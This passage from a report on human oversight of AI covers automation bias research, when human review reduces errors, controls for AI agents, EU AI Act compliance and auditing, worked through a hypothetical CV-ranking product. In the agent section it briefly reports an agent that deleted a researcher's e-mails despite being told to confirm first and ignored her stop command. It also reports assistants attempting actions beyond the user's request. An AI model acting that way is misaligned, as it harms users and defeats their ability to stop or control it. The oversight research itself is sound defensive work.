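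Yet these professionals did not follow the AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

The two hiring experiments therefore found different levels of deference to AI. Wilson's participants had little time to review full CVs and nothing to gain from a good choice, while the professionals saw a short table of characteristics, had money at stake and knew how the AI worked. Any of these differences could explain the gap. In both experiments, human reviewers let discrimination through, which is a problem for any employer that relies on recruiters to correct a biased ranking.

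### Which remedies helped

The EU AI Act asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias, but researchers have tested more active remedies than awareness.

| Remedy | Did it help? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Yes, in one randomised trial | The trial tested two cues together |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Yes, but many people still give up a correct answer | Little evidence from long working days |
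| Explanations | Sometimes | Results vary with the format and the reader |
| Training | Not enough by itself | These trials did not compare AI-trained people with untrained ones |
| Slower review | Unclear | Studies of time pressure disagree |
| Accountability | Probably | No reliable figure for the size of the effect |

The best direct evidence is for confidence scores. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, plus a confidence score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other AI models supplied the scores. The doctors who saw this information did 7.6 percentage points better than the rest, with a plausible range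 of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

A traffic light for the CV product would show green for the faulty ranking if three other models also undervalued long careers, because they would agree with it. The provider would need to try the scores on the test pairs from its response plan before showing them to recruiters.

According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. In the dermatology study, all the doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet they gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. A randomised trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI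 alone.

An alternative is to collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this method is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. For the CV product, a recruiter could score CVs without seeing the AI's ranking, and a second recruiter could settle the cases where the score and the ranking differ widely. This takes longer than reading a ranked list, so the employer would probably have to limit it to a sample of CVs.

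The studies conflict most over whether explanations help. In a 2026 radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* adds that a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Digital Health Insights reported on an experiment with skin images, which found that explanations could do more harm than good and that lay people were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident. In another randomised study, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

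One explanation for the conflict is that a model's reasons help only when checking them is much easier than doing the task. A recruiter can quickly check whether an applicant lacks a required licence, but can't easily check whether someone is "a weaker fit for a fast-moving team", a claim that may reflect a bias in the model towards younger people.

Links to sources carry a similar risk. When the dermatology doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no source supporting the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the links at random, so harder questions might account for part of this difference, and the number of cases is small.

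Training is more popular than the evidence for it justifies. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from AI errors, although untrained doctors might have done even worse. In the CV experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. They were then up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This shift included choosing Asian candidates less often for low-paid jobs, so it did not simply make choices fairer.

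*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous, so it is unclear whether giving people more time would help them catch AI errors. In one trial cited in *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients but also took longer, so the improvement may have come from the advice or the extra time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new display to check an AI agent's work found errors sooner and felt more confident, but were not measurably more accurate.

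The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts, but gives no figure for its effect. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. For example, if an employer requires recruiters to give a written reason for every override of an AI's ranking of candidates but not for accepting the ranking, recruiters have an incentive to accept it. Asking them to justify a random sample of both overrides and acceptances would remove that incentive.

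### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can also introduce errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers may add mistakes and biases of their own. Whether review helps overall depends on three numbers:

- *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
- *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

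The remaining error rate is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. The first term is the rate of errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the rate of errors the reviewer added. Review reduces errors only if ed > (1 − e)f.

To use hypothetical numbers, suppose the CV product makes 1,000 decisions a day about who reaches the top 100, and 4% are wrong. Those 40 errors are 20 people wrongly left out of the top 100 and the 20 who took their places. A recruiter reviews every decision, catches 40% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions. She corrects 16 errors and adds about 10, so the total falls only from 40 to about 34.

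At 90 seconds per decision, the review takes 25 hours of work a day, more than three full-time jobs. The employer pays for almost four hours of work for each error it avoids. The result is also sensitive to the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

| Correct decisions wrongly overturned (f) | Errors left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 1.67% | 40, the same as without review |
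| 2% | 43 |
| 5% | 72 |

Correct decisions outnumber errors by 24 to one in this example, so a small rise in wrong overrides cancels a large share of the benefit. With these catch and override rates, review reduces errors only if the product is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. If the provider cuts the error rate to 2%, the same recruiter's review raises the number of errors from 20 to about 22.

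Measured values can be much worse than the illustrative ones. The dermatology doctors avoided about 34% of the AI's errors and were wrong in about 10% of the cases the AI got right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Assuming each disagreement led to a correction, review at those rates would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

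The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed, either. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those two points off. A reviewer may therefore be more useful for a product that makes a few large mistakes than for one that makes many small ones.

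Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can backfire, because it usually raises both d, the share of errors they catch, and f, the share of correct outputs they wrongly overturn. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell errors from correct output and how readily they object. The first, called sensitivity, is d′ = z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The recruiter who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 2.07.

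Suppose a warning makes her readier to object but no better at judging CVs. At the same sensitivity, she might catch 70% of the errors but would overturn about 6% of the correct decisions, and total errors would rise to 70 a day. A test that counted only caught errors would show a great improvement, so the employer also has to measure wrong overrides by including correct but surprising decisions in the test.

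Evidence from real hiring suggests that wrong overrides are common enough to matter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a job test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average. According to the review, this does not mean that less human discretion is better everywhere. Managers may have had reasons that the researchers' measures of a good hire did not capture.

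The formula counts all errors equally, but an employer may care more about wrongly rejecting a strong applicant than about interviewing a weak one, since it can still reject the weak one after the interview. The total also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose the 16 errors that the recruiter corrects are all weak candidates in the top 100. The 20 people whom the product wrongly left out then stay rejected, and if most of them are over 50, the review has reduced the number of errors without correcting the discrimination.

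People may also disagree on what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer protecting applicants' rights need not accept the provider's statistical definition of fairness and must consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition. Two careful reviewers could therefore differ on whether an override corrected a mistake or caused one. The employer can still measure d and f for clear cases, such as when the product failed to recognise an applicant's required qualification.

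### What laboratory tasks leave out

AI errors are much more frequent in most experiments than in a working product. Half the AI advice was wrong for some of the doctors in Pakistan, and 30% was wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that was closer to normal use, with AI errors in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. A person's automation bias can therefore be strong and still cause little harm overall if the AI is rarely wrong.

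Rare errors may also be harder to catch. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously judge scans differently when a reading list contains an unusually high share of cancers. Similarly, people who see an AI error in every second case may become more suspicious than a recruiter who sees one in 25. If so, laboratory catch rates overstate how often recruiters using the CV product would catch errors. The faulty update would make errors more common overnight, but a recruiter used to good rankings would have no reason to change her habits that Monday.

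Participants also don't get as tired as people who check AI output for a living. The CV experiment took about 25 minutes and the six cases in Pakistan took 75 minutes, while the recruiters in the worked example would share 25 hours of checking every day. The Pakistan trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue on long shifts and financial incentives that favour speed among the factors that can worsen automation bias. The trial did not vary any of these, so it could not measure their effects.

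Real stakes might make people more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was weaker where experts did a task from their own job, and stronger where online workers judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of. The survey suggests that many participants lacked an incentive to check. This can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice even on familiar work, though they had no patient in front of them and no one to answer to afterwards.

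Pressure from managers could lead recruiters to override AI recommendations too rarely or too often. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that employees care how others see them because this can affect promotions and layoffs. A recruiter whose manager counts overrides may avoid them even when she has doubts, while one who wants to look independent may reject good advice. When the Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants, they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. Employers that measure recruiters only by how quickly they fill a shortlist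 encourage them to accept the AI's ranking.

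## Designing oversight for products in use

A usable oversight design specifies who reviews which decisions, what information they see and how much time they have. It also specifies what they can change, how they can stop the product, and what happens when nobody is available. An employer that tells a recruiter to "keep an eye on" its hiring product, for example, has not yet designed any oversight.

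Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing this down, which covers the task and up to three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, someone examines results in bulk and can retrain or redesign the product. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the company's contracts. The employer's evening age count belongs to the systemic layer, because individual rejections would not reveal the faulty update.

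Gaube and colleagues tried the template on a hiring system that scores recorded interviews. A hiring manager checks individual scores, a technician watches for differences between groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. Filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. However, the completed example lets everyone intervene at their own discretion and sets no numerical threshold at which they must act. It also doesn't cover what happens when an overseer is away.

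### Where oversight breaks down

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need to have the right information, spot it and interpret it correctly to notice a problem. To respond, they need the ability to act and an intervention that is practical at that moment. Studies of people working with AI products show how these conditions can fail.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they still make the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that some alerts came too late, because the software was slow or clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached staff to write notes during the visit. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about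 missing medical history, so Penda relaxed the threshold before clinicians learned to ignore them.

People can also misread the information they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. An overseer of the CV product could make the same mistake by reading 50 good CVs from the top 100 and concluding that the ranking works.

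Human review is sometimes impractical. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, according to a systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). The paper argues that each override is valuable evidence of what an expert prefers for a particular patient, whereas people usually blame bad alerts or tired clinicians. The paper's claim holds only if the clinician considered the alert rather than dismissing it out of habit. Comparable figures for live hiring and welfare systems appear to be scarce, so an employer would have to collect its own.

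A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose reviewers override 10 of 1,000 decisions in each of these hypothetical cases:

| Case | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor product, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor product, reviewer with poor judgement | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

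The override rate is 1% in every case. To tell the cases apart, the employer needs to know how many of the decisions that reviewers accepted were wrong. A second person can check a random sample of these without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If a sample of 50 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 6%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more requires a sample of about 300 with no errors.

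The employer can also plant cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Records of whether the reviewer opened the CV, and for how long, can show that no real review took place, though a long viewing time doesn't prove that the review was good. If the override rate stays at 1% after a product update that suddenly doubles the number of errors, the reviewers are probably not paying attention.

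Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. A high share could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them or had deliberately disagreed. For comparison, Penda also ran the system silently for a group of clinicians who received no alerts. In the first month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who received alerts than among those who didn't, so the alerts were changing little. Reviewers at Penda found the alerts generally sound, which pointed to a problem with how clinicians used them. After Penda added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, the share fell substantially.

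This shows that a company can find out why people ignore a system. But the measure improves whenever clinicians follow the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that they became better at catching the AI's mistakes. Penda also carried out the study with OpenAI, which makes the model.

### How often people approve what agents do

Most field data on agents comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that they judge a plan more carefully than a single command. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

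Anthropic also planted errors when it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

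Independent evidence also suggests that approval is often superficial. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was nearly the same (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), so telling overseers about past incidents may do little by itself to make them review more closely. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports.

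Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work, but the data doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

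### Why agents are harder to oversee

Suppose the CV provider turns its product into an agent that reads applications, checks qualifications, books interviews and writes to applicants. If it takes five actions per application, it takes 5,000 a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds approving each action would need almost 14 hours to approve them all.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to choose what people should review. Reviewing every step removes the reason for using an agent, while reviewing only the combined results can come too late to prevent harm that builds up from many small steps. If people approve a plan instead, its details can still be wrong. For example, "Send rejections to unsuccessful applicants" is a sensible plan, even if the list of recipients is unfair.

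Some agent actions can't be undone, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person after such an action only notifies them and gives them no control over it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the almost one million agent actions it sampled were irreversible, although a model classified the actions and nearly half the sample was in software engineering. The share would be much higher for the CV agent, since 900 of its 5,000 daily actions, or 18%, are rejection e-mails.

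### Four ways to control an agent

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Someone could stop any step | People stop reading, and the work slows down |
| A person approves risky actions only | Saves attention for the steps that matter | Someone or something must recognise the risky steps |
| Limits set in advance | Work at any speed and at any hour | Can miss cases that nobody foresaw |
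| Monitoring with a power to stop | Can catch unexpected behaviour | Comes too late for irreversible steps |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared versions of the first three methods. In a simulated day of office and travel tasks, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant that attempted 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the seven. They blocked 54% when a model approved safe actions and passed the rest to them, and 40% when they set their own rules in advance.

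The last result shows that people avoid committing themselves to advance limits more than it shows that such limits fail, because most of the rules set no limit. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Whenever a "never" rule applied, it blocked the action automatically. The evidence is weaker because nothing real was at stake and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended.

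Limits also need reliable enforcement. In a separate test by Yan, a language model sorted software tools by their consequences, and its mistakes let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan also describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her e-mails anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access rather than send it an instruction.

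Automated checks can help identify risky actions. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone too far. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Companies combine these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before consequential steps, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refuses some tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

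For the CV agent, the strongest protection would be to keep rejections reversible for as long as possible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recoverable deletion for this purpose. The agent could queue rejections but have no permission to send them. Recruiters would approve interviews, and the overseer would check the queue as a whole before midnight. The provider should also log every action. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

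### Whether agents can meet Article 14

Legal scholars disagree about whether agents can comply with Article 14, the AI Act's human oversight article. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Baum and colleagues think oversight can take place mainly before and after the agent acts. A person first sets the agent's rules, values and conditions for handing over to a human, then inspects the logs afterwards and revises the rules. They think this is arguably in line with Article 14.

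In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude more narrowly that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They class agents that screen CVs as high-risk. Many other agents are not high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

Baum and colleagues have a reasonable case under the text, because outside biometric identification it doesn't require a person to approve each output. But overseers must be able to interrupt the system, so rules written in advance are not enough on their own. Baum and colleagues accept this and reserve live intervention for the conditions that the rules specify. It is harder to say whether oversight is effective when the overseer could step in but would rarely notice a reason to. Courts have not ruled on this because the duty does not yet apply.

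A CV agent with a fixed model version, complete logs and a queue for rejections would have a good chance of complying. An agent that rewrites its own selection criteria after every shortlist would be much harder to defend, because the overseer might not know which criteria it had used.

### Reviewers who take the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that the reviewer may serve mainly to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Oversight can then create an illusion of control while shifting responsibility away from the product's designers. McClune (2026) adds in an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that AI systems penalise the person whom the Act requires to override them.

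This can happen in the CV example without anyone intending it. If the overseer has one hour to approve 900 rejections and spends 30 seconds on each CV, she can read 120. If the employer records all 900 as "human reviewed", she would take the blame for 780 decisions she had no time to check.

Some evidence supports the usual view that oversight works when the overseer has enough time, authority and information. Penda's clinicians acted on more alerts once they received them earlier and had coaching, and developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. Neither finding shows that well-equipped overseers prevent harm. After a failure, someone can also always say that the overseer needed more time, so an employer should state in advance how much time and information are enough, and test whether the overseer catches errors under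 those conditions.

Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent's rules is responsible for explaining any harm it causes, even if they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. For the CV agent, that could be the managers who chose its rules rather than the overseer on duty that evening.

### An oversight specification for the CV product

This specification is for the original ranking product, not the agent. The employer writes it with the provider's help. All the figures are invented.

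| Decision | Reviewer | Information | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview | Recruiter | The top 100 CVs, with access to the other 900 | 90 seconds per CV | Choose any of the 1,000 applicants |
| Whether tonight's rejections go out | Overseer or trained deputy | Age count, model and prompt versions, and 50 CVs without scores | 90 minutes, starting at 18:00 | Reinstate an applicant, hold the e-mails or switch the ranking off |
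| Whether to reverse a rejection that an applicant contests | Recruiter who did not handle the application | Full CV and the applicant's comments | 15 minutes, within five working days | Reopen the application |
| Whether the product still works as intended | Provider's duty engineer | Results by age from all employers | Half a day a month, and after every update | Switch the ranking off for every employer |
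| Whether the oversight works | Employer's compliance officer | Planted CVs caught, overrides and missed checks | Half a day a month | Suspend the product or change the overseer's workload |

The overseer's 50 CVs are 40 rejected ones, nine from the top 100 and one planted CV that two senior recruiters agreed belongs in the top 100. She judges each CV before seeing what the product decided. If she finds four or more strong candidates among the 40 rejected CVs, she holds the e-mails. With 20 wrong rejections among the 900, she would reach this limit by chance about one evening in 100. The faulty update would roughly double the wrong rejections, but she would still reach the limit only about one evening in ten. The age count therefore remains the main protection against that fault, while the sample can reveal problems unrelated to age.

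If no overseer has recorded the evening check by 10:00 the next morning, the rejections stay on hold and the ranking switches off automatically, leaving recruiters with an unranked list. Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent, which must ask a person after repeated blocked actions. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the software ends the session.

The overseer, her deputy and the head of recruitment can pause the ranking for this employer. The duty engineer and the incident commander can pause it for all employers. Any recruiter can also put a single applicant's rejection on hold.

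**How the employer treats applicants during a pause:**

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Same evening | No rejections go out. Interviews that recruiters have already arranged go ahead. |
| Next working day | Recruiters read the CVs in random order, without scores, starting with the jobs that close soonest. |
| After two working days | Applicants still waiting receive a message with a new decision date and the name of a person to contact. |
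| After five working days | The employer extends closing dates or brings in more readers. It rejects nobody because of the backlog. |
| After the restart | Recruiters' decisions stand. The product ranks only applications that nobody has read. |

Reading 1,000 CVs at 30 seconds each takes eight hours and 20 minutes, so the employer should choose three recruiters in advance to share the work. Without them, managers would have a strong reason to restart the ranking too early.

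The employer judges the overseer by how many planted CVs she catches. She sees about 20 of them a month. If she misses more than five, the compliance officer first checks whether she had the full 90 minutes and whether the screen worked, then offers a shorter sample or more training. The specification also limits her responsibility: "You answer for the checks listed here, on evenings when you had the time and information listed here. You do not answer for CVs that you were not asked to read."

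## How auditors check the documents and the practice

An auditor can read the CV product's response plan, responsibility matrix and oversight specification in an afternoon and judge whether they would work if everyone followed them. Checking whether people do follow them takes longer, because the auditor has to compare records with the plan, call the duty engineer at night and watch somebody roll the product back. Some kinds of audit require very little of this practical testing.

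### Four kinds of check

| Check | Who pays | What the checker may see | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | Usually everything, within the scope that management or the board sets | The company's own auditors found no serious problem |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | The company, which chooses its certifier | A sample of documents, records and staff within the agreed scope | The company manages AI as the standard requires |
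| EU conformity assessment | The provider | Everything the provider has, if it assesses itself | The provider declares that the product meets the AI Act |
| Inspection by an authority | The public | Documents and data, and source code under strict conditions | The authority found no breach in what it examined |

Internal auditors often see the most, because they can ask colleagues for logs without negotiating a contract. But they work for the company they are judging. At the CV provider, an internal auditor who reports to the head of product would have to criticise the person who approved the update. That criticism is easier to make if the auditor reports to the board instead.

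ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from December 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The certifier first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't show that the product's rankings are fair. It also covers only the activities listed in its scope, so an employer that sees the certificate on the CV provider's website should check that the scope includes the CV product.

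The certificate doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act either. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale in the EU. For hiring products, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly handle some biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices.

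The CE mark on the CV product will therefore mean that the provider has checked its own work and accepts legal responsibility for it. If the provider's staff didn't think to test for age bias, they could easily leave it out of the assessment too. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the provider would have to repeat it for an update like Monday's.

The inspecting authority is the only one of these checkers that the company neither employs nor pays. It can demand documents and the data used to train and test the product. It can see the source code only if it needs to and has exhausted other ways of checking. An inspection does not normally end with a certificate, and a company with no findings against it may never have been inspected.

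### EN 18286 and presumed compliance

EN 18286 is the European standard for quality management under the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Official Journal now cites it through a Commission decision that made it applicable on 14 October 2026.

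The citation creates a presumption of conformity, but only for providers that actually follow the standard. Normally a provider has to show that it complies. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which can rebut the presumption by showing that the provider doesn't comply.

It also covers only the parts of the Act that the standard addresses. An annex to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment in October 2025, matches the clauses mainly to Article 17 on quality management and Article 72 on post-market monitoring. The annex does not list Article 14 on human oversight, so a provider could follow EN 18286 in full and gain no presumption that its product meets that article. The other standards requested for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's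 research service.

It is also legally uncertain whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 of the Act grants high-risk systems this presumption for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but the draft standard's annex also lists Article 17. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a provider should treat EN 18286 as strong evidence of compliance with Article 17 and keep its own proof as well.

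The table summarises five clauses of the October 2025 draft. The published final version has different numbering and some other changes, so a provider should work from that version.

| Clause in the draft | What it requires | What an auditor could ask the CV provider |
|---|---|---|
| Roles (5.3) | Responsibility and decision-making authority for every AI system, including who is consulted or informed | Who could have stopped Monday's update? |
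| Operation (9.1) | Every version identifiable, linked to its documents and traceable to the companies that received it | Which employers had the faulty version on Tuesday? |
| Post-market monitoring (9.4) | Active, systematic monitoring, with a definition of what counts as a breach | How low must the age count fall before somebody acts? |
| Serious incidents (9.5) | Investigation of causes, reports within the time limits, and a way for deployers to report incidents and suspend use | How would the employer report a fault on a Saturday? |
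| Nonconformities (9.6) | Correction, a search for causes and similar cases, and a review of whether the repair worked | Does another product use the same prompt? |

A nonconformity is any failure to meet a requirement, so the term covers much more than serious incidents. For example, if the overseer finds the wrong model version in the evening report, the provider has to correct the report, look for the cause and keep evidence of both, even if no applicant was harmed.

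The monitoring clause suits the CV fault well. A breach can be a single event, several events over a set period, or a gradual shift in performance. The plan's daily and five-day limits for the age count are examples of the first two. If the provider needs the deployer's help to monitor the product, the draft requires the provider to put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. This would give the CV provider a reason to tell every employer to count results by age.

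The draft doesn't require incident drills, and it only recommends that procedures name the key internal contacts for serious incidents, so a provider could conform without listing anyone to call at night. It also omits the two-day limit for a widespread infringement, which could apply to the CV fault. An auditor who worked only from the draft might approve a plan that allows 15 days for that fault.

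BSI's *BS EN 18286* (2026) describes the standard as primarily for organisations that provide AI systems. Auditing the provider against it would not show whether the employer gives its overseer enough time, so somebody has to audit the employer separately.

Outsiders may also find it hard to learn why the standards contain what they do. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the standards.

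### What an auditor requests and tests

The table applies both the design test (whether a control would work) and the operation test (whether it did work) to the CV product. Where the law sets no specific requirement, the requirement comes from the company's own plan.

| Item | Requirement | Document requested | Test of design | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Detect faults and report serious incidents on time (Articles 17, 72 and 73) | Response plan and a log of every alarm, including false ones | Follow the age fault through the plan and see which trigger it sets off | Repeat the age count for past evenings and compare the times of alarms and holds |
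| Plan | Contain a fault within the plan's time limits | Rollback instructions and a list of usable versions | Check that the supplier still offers the old model | Time a rollback |
| Matrix | Set out who is responsible (Article 17) | Matrix, list of deputies and supplier contract | Look for one accountable person per row, with the software permissions to match | Call the named person at night |
| Matrix | Approve every new model or prompt | Release records and test results | Try to release a change to a test copy without approval | Trace past releases back to a dated approval |
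| Oversight | Let people override and stop the product (Article 14) | Oversight specification and instructions for use | Use an overseer's account to reinstate the applicant ranked 300th in a test copy | Tell the overseer to stop the test copy, without warning her first |
| Oversight | Give overseers competence, authority and support (Article 26) | Rota, training records and job description | Compare the hours on the rota with the work listed | Plant known errors for her to find |

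The auditor should choose which alarms and releases to examine, because the provider would naturally pick the ones with tidy records. She also needs a complete list to choose from. To check that the provider's release log is complete, she can compare it with the model and prompt versions in the product's own logs. A version that appears in the product's logs but not in the release log reached customers without a recorded release.

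#### Timing a rollback

The plan gives the engineer four hours from the alarm to restore the old version, rank the day's applications again and repeat the age count. To test this, the auditor loads a deliberately biased version into a test copy of the product. She times the response from when the duty engineer's phone rings until the new ranking passes the age count. Restoring the old version might take 20 minutes, but if ranking the applications again takes another five hours, the provider has missed its limit.

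The person who wrote the rollback instructions shouldn't carry them out in this test, because they may remember steps they didn't write down. Afterwards, the auditor looks up someone who applied for one job during the simulated fault and then applied for a second. If that applicant still has the old, unfair score, the rollback was incomplete.

#### Calling the named person

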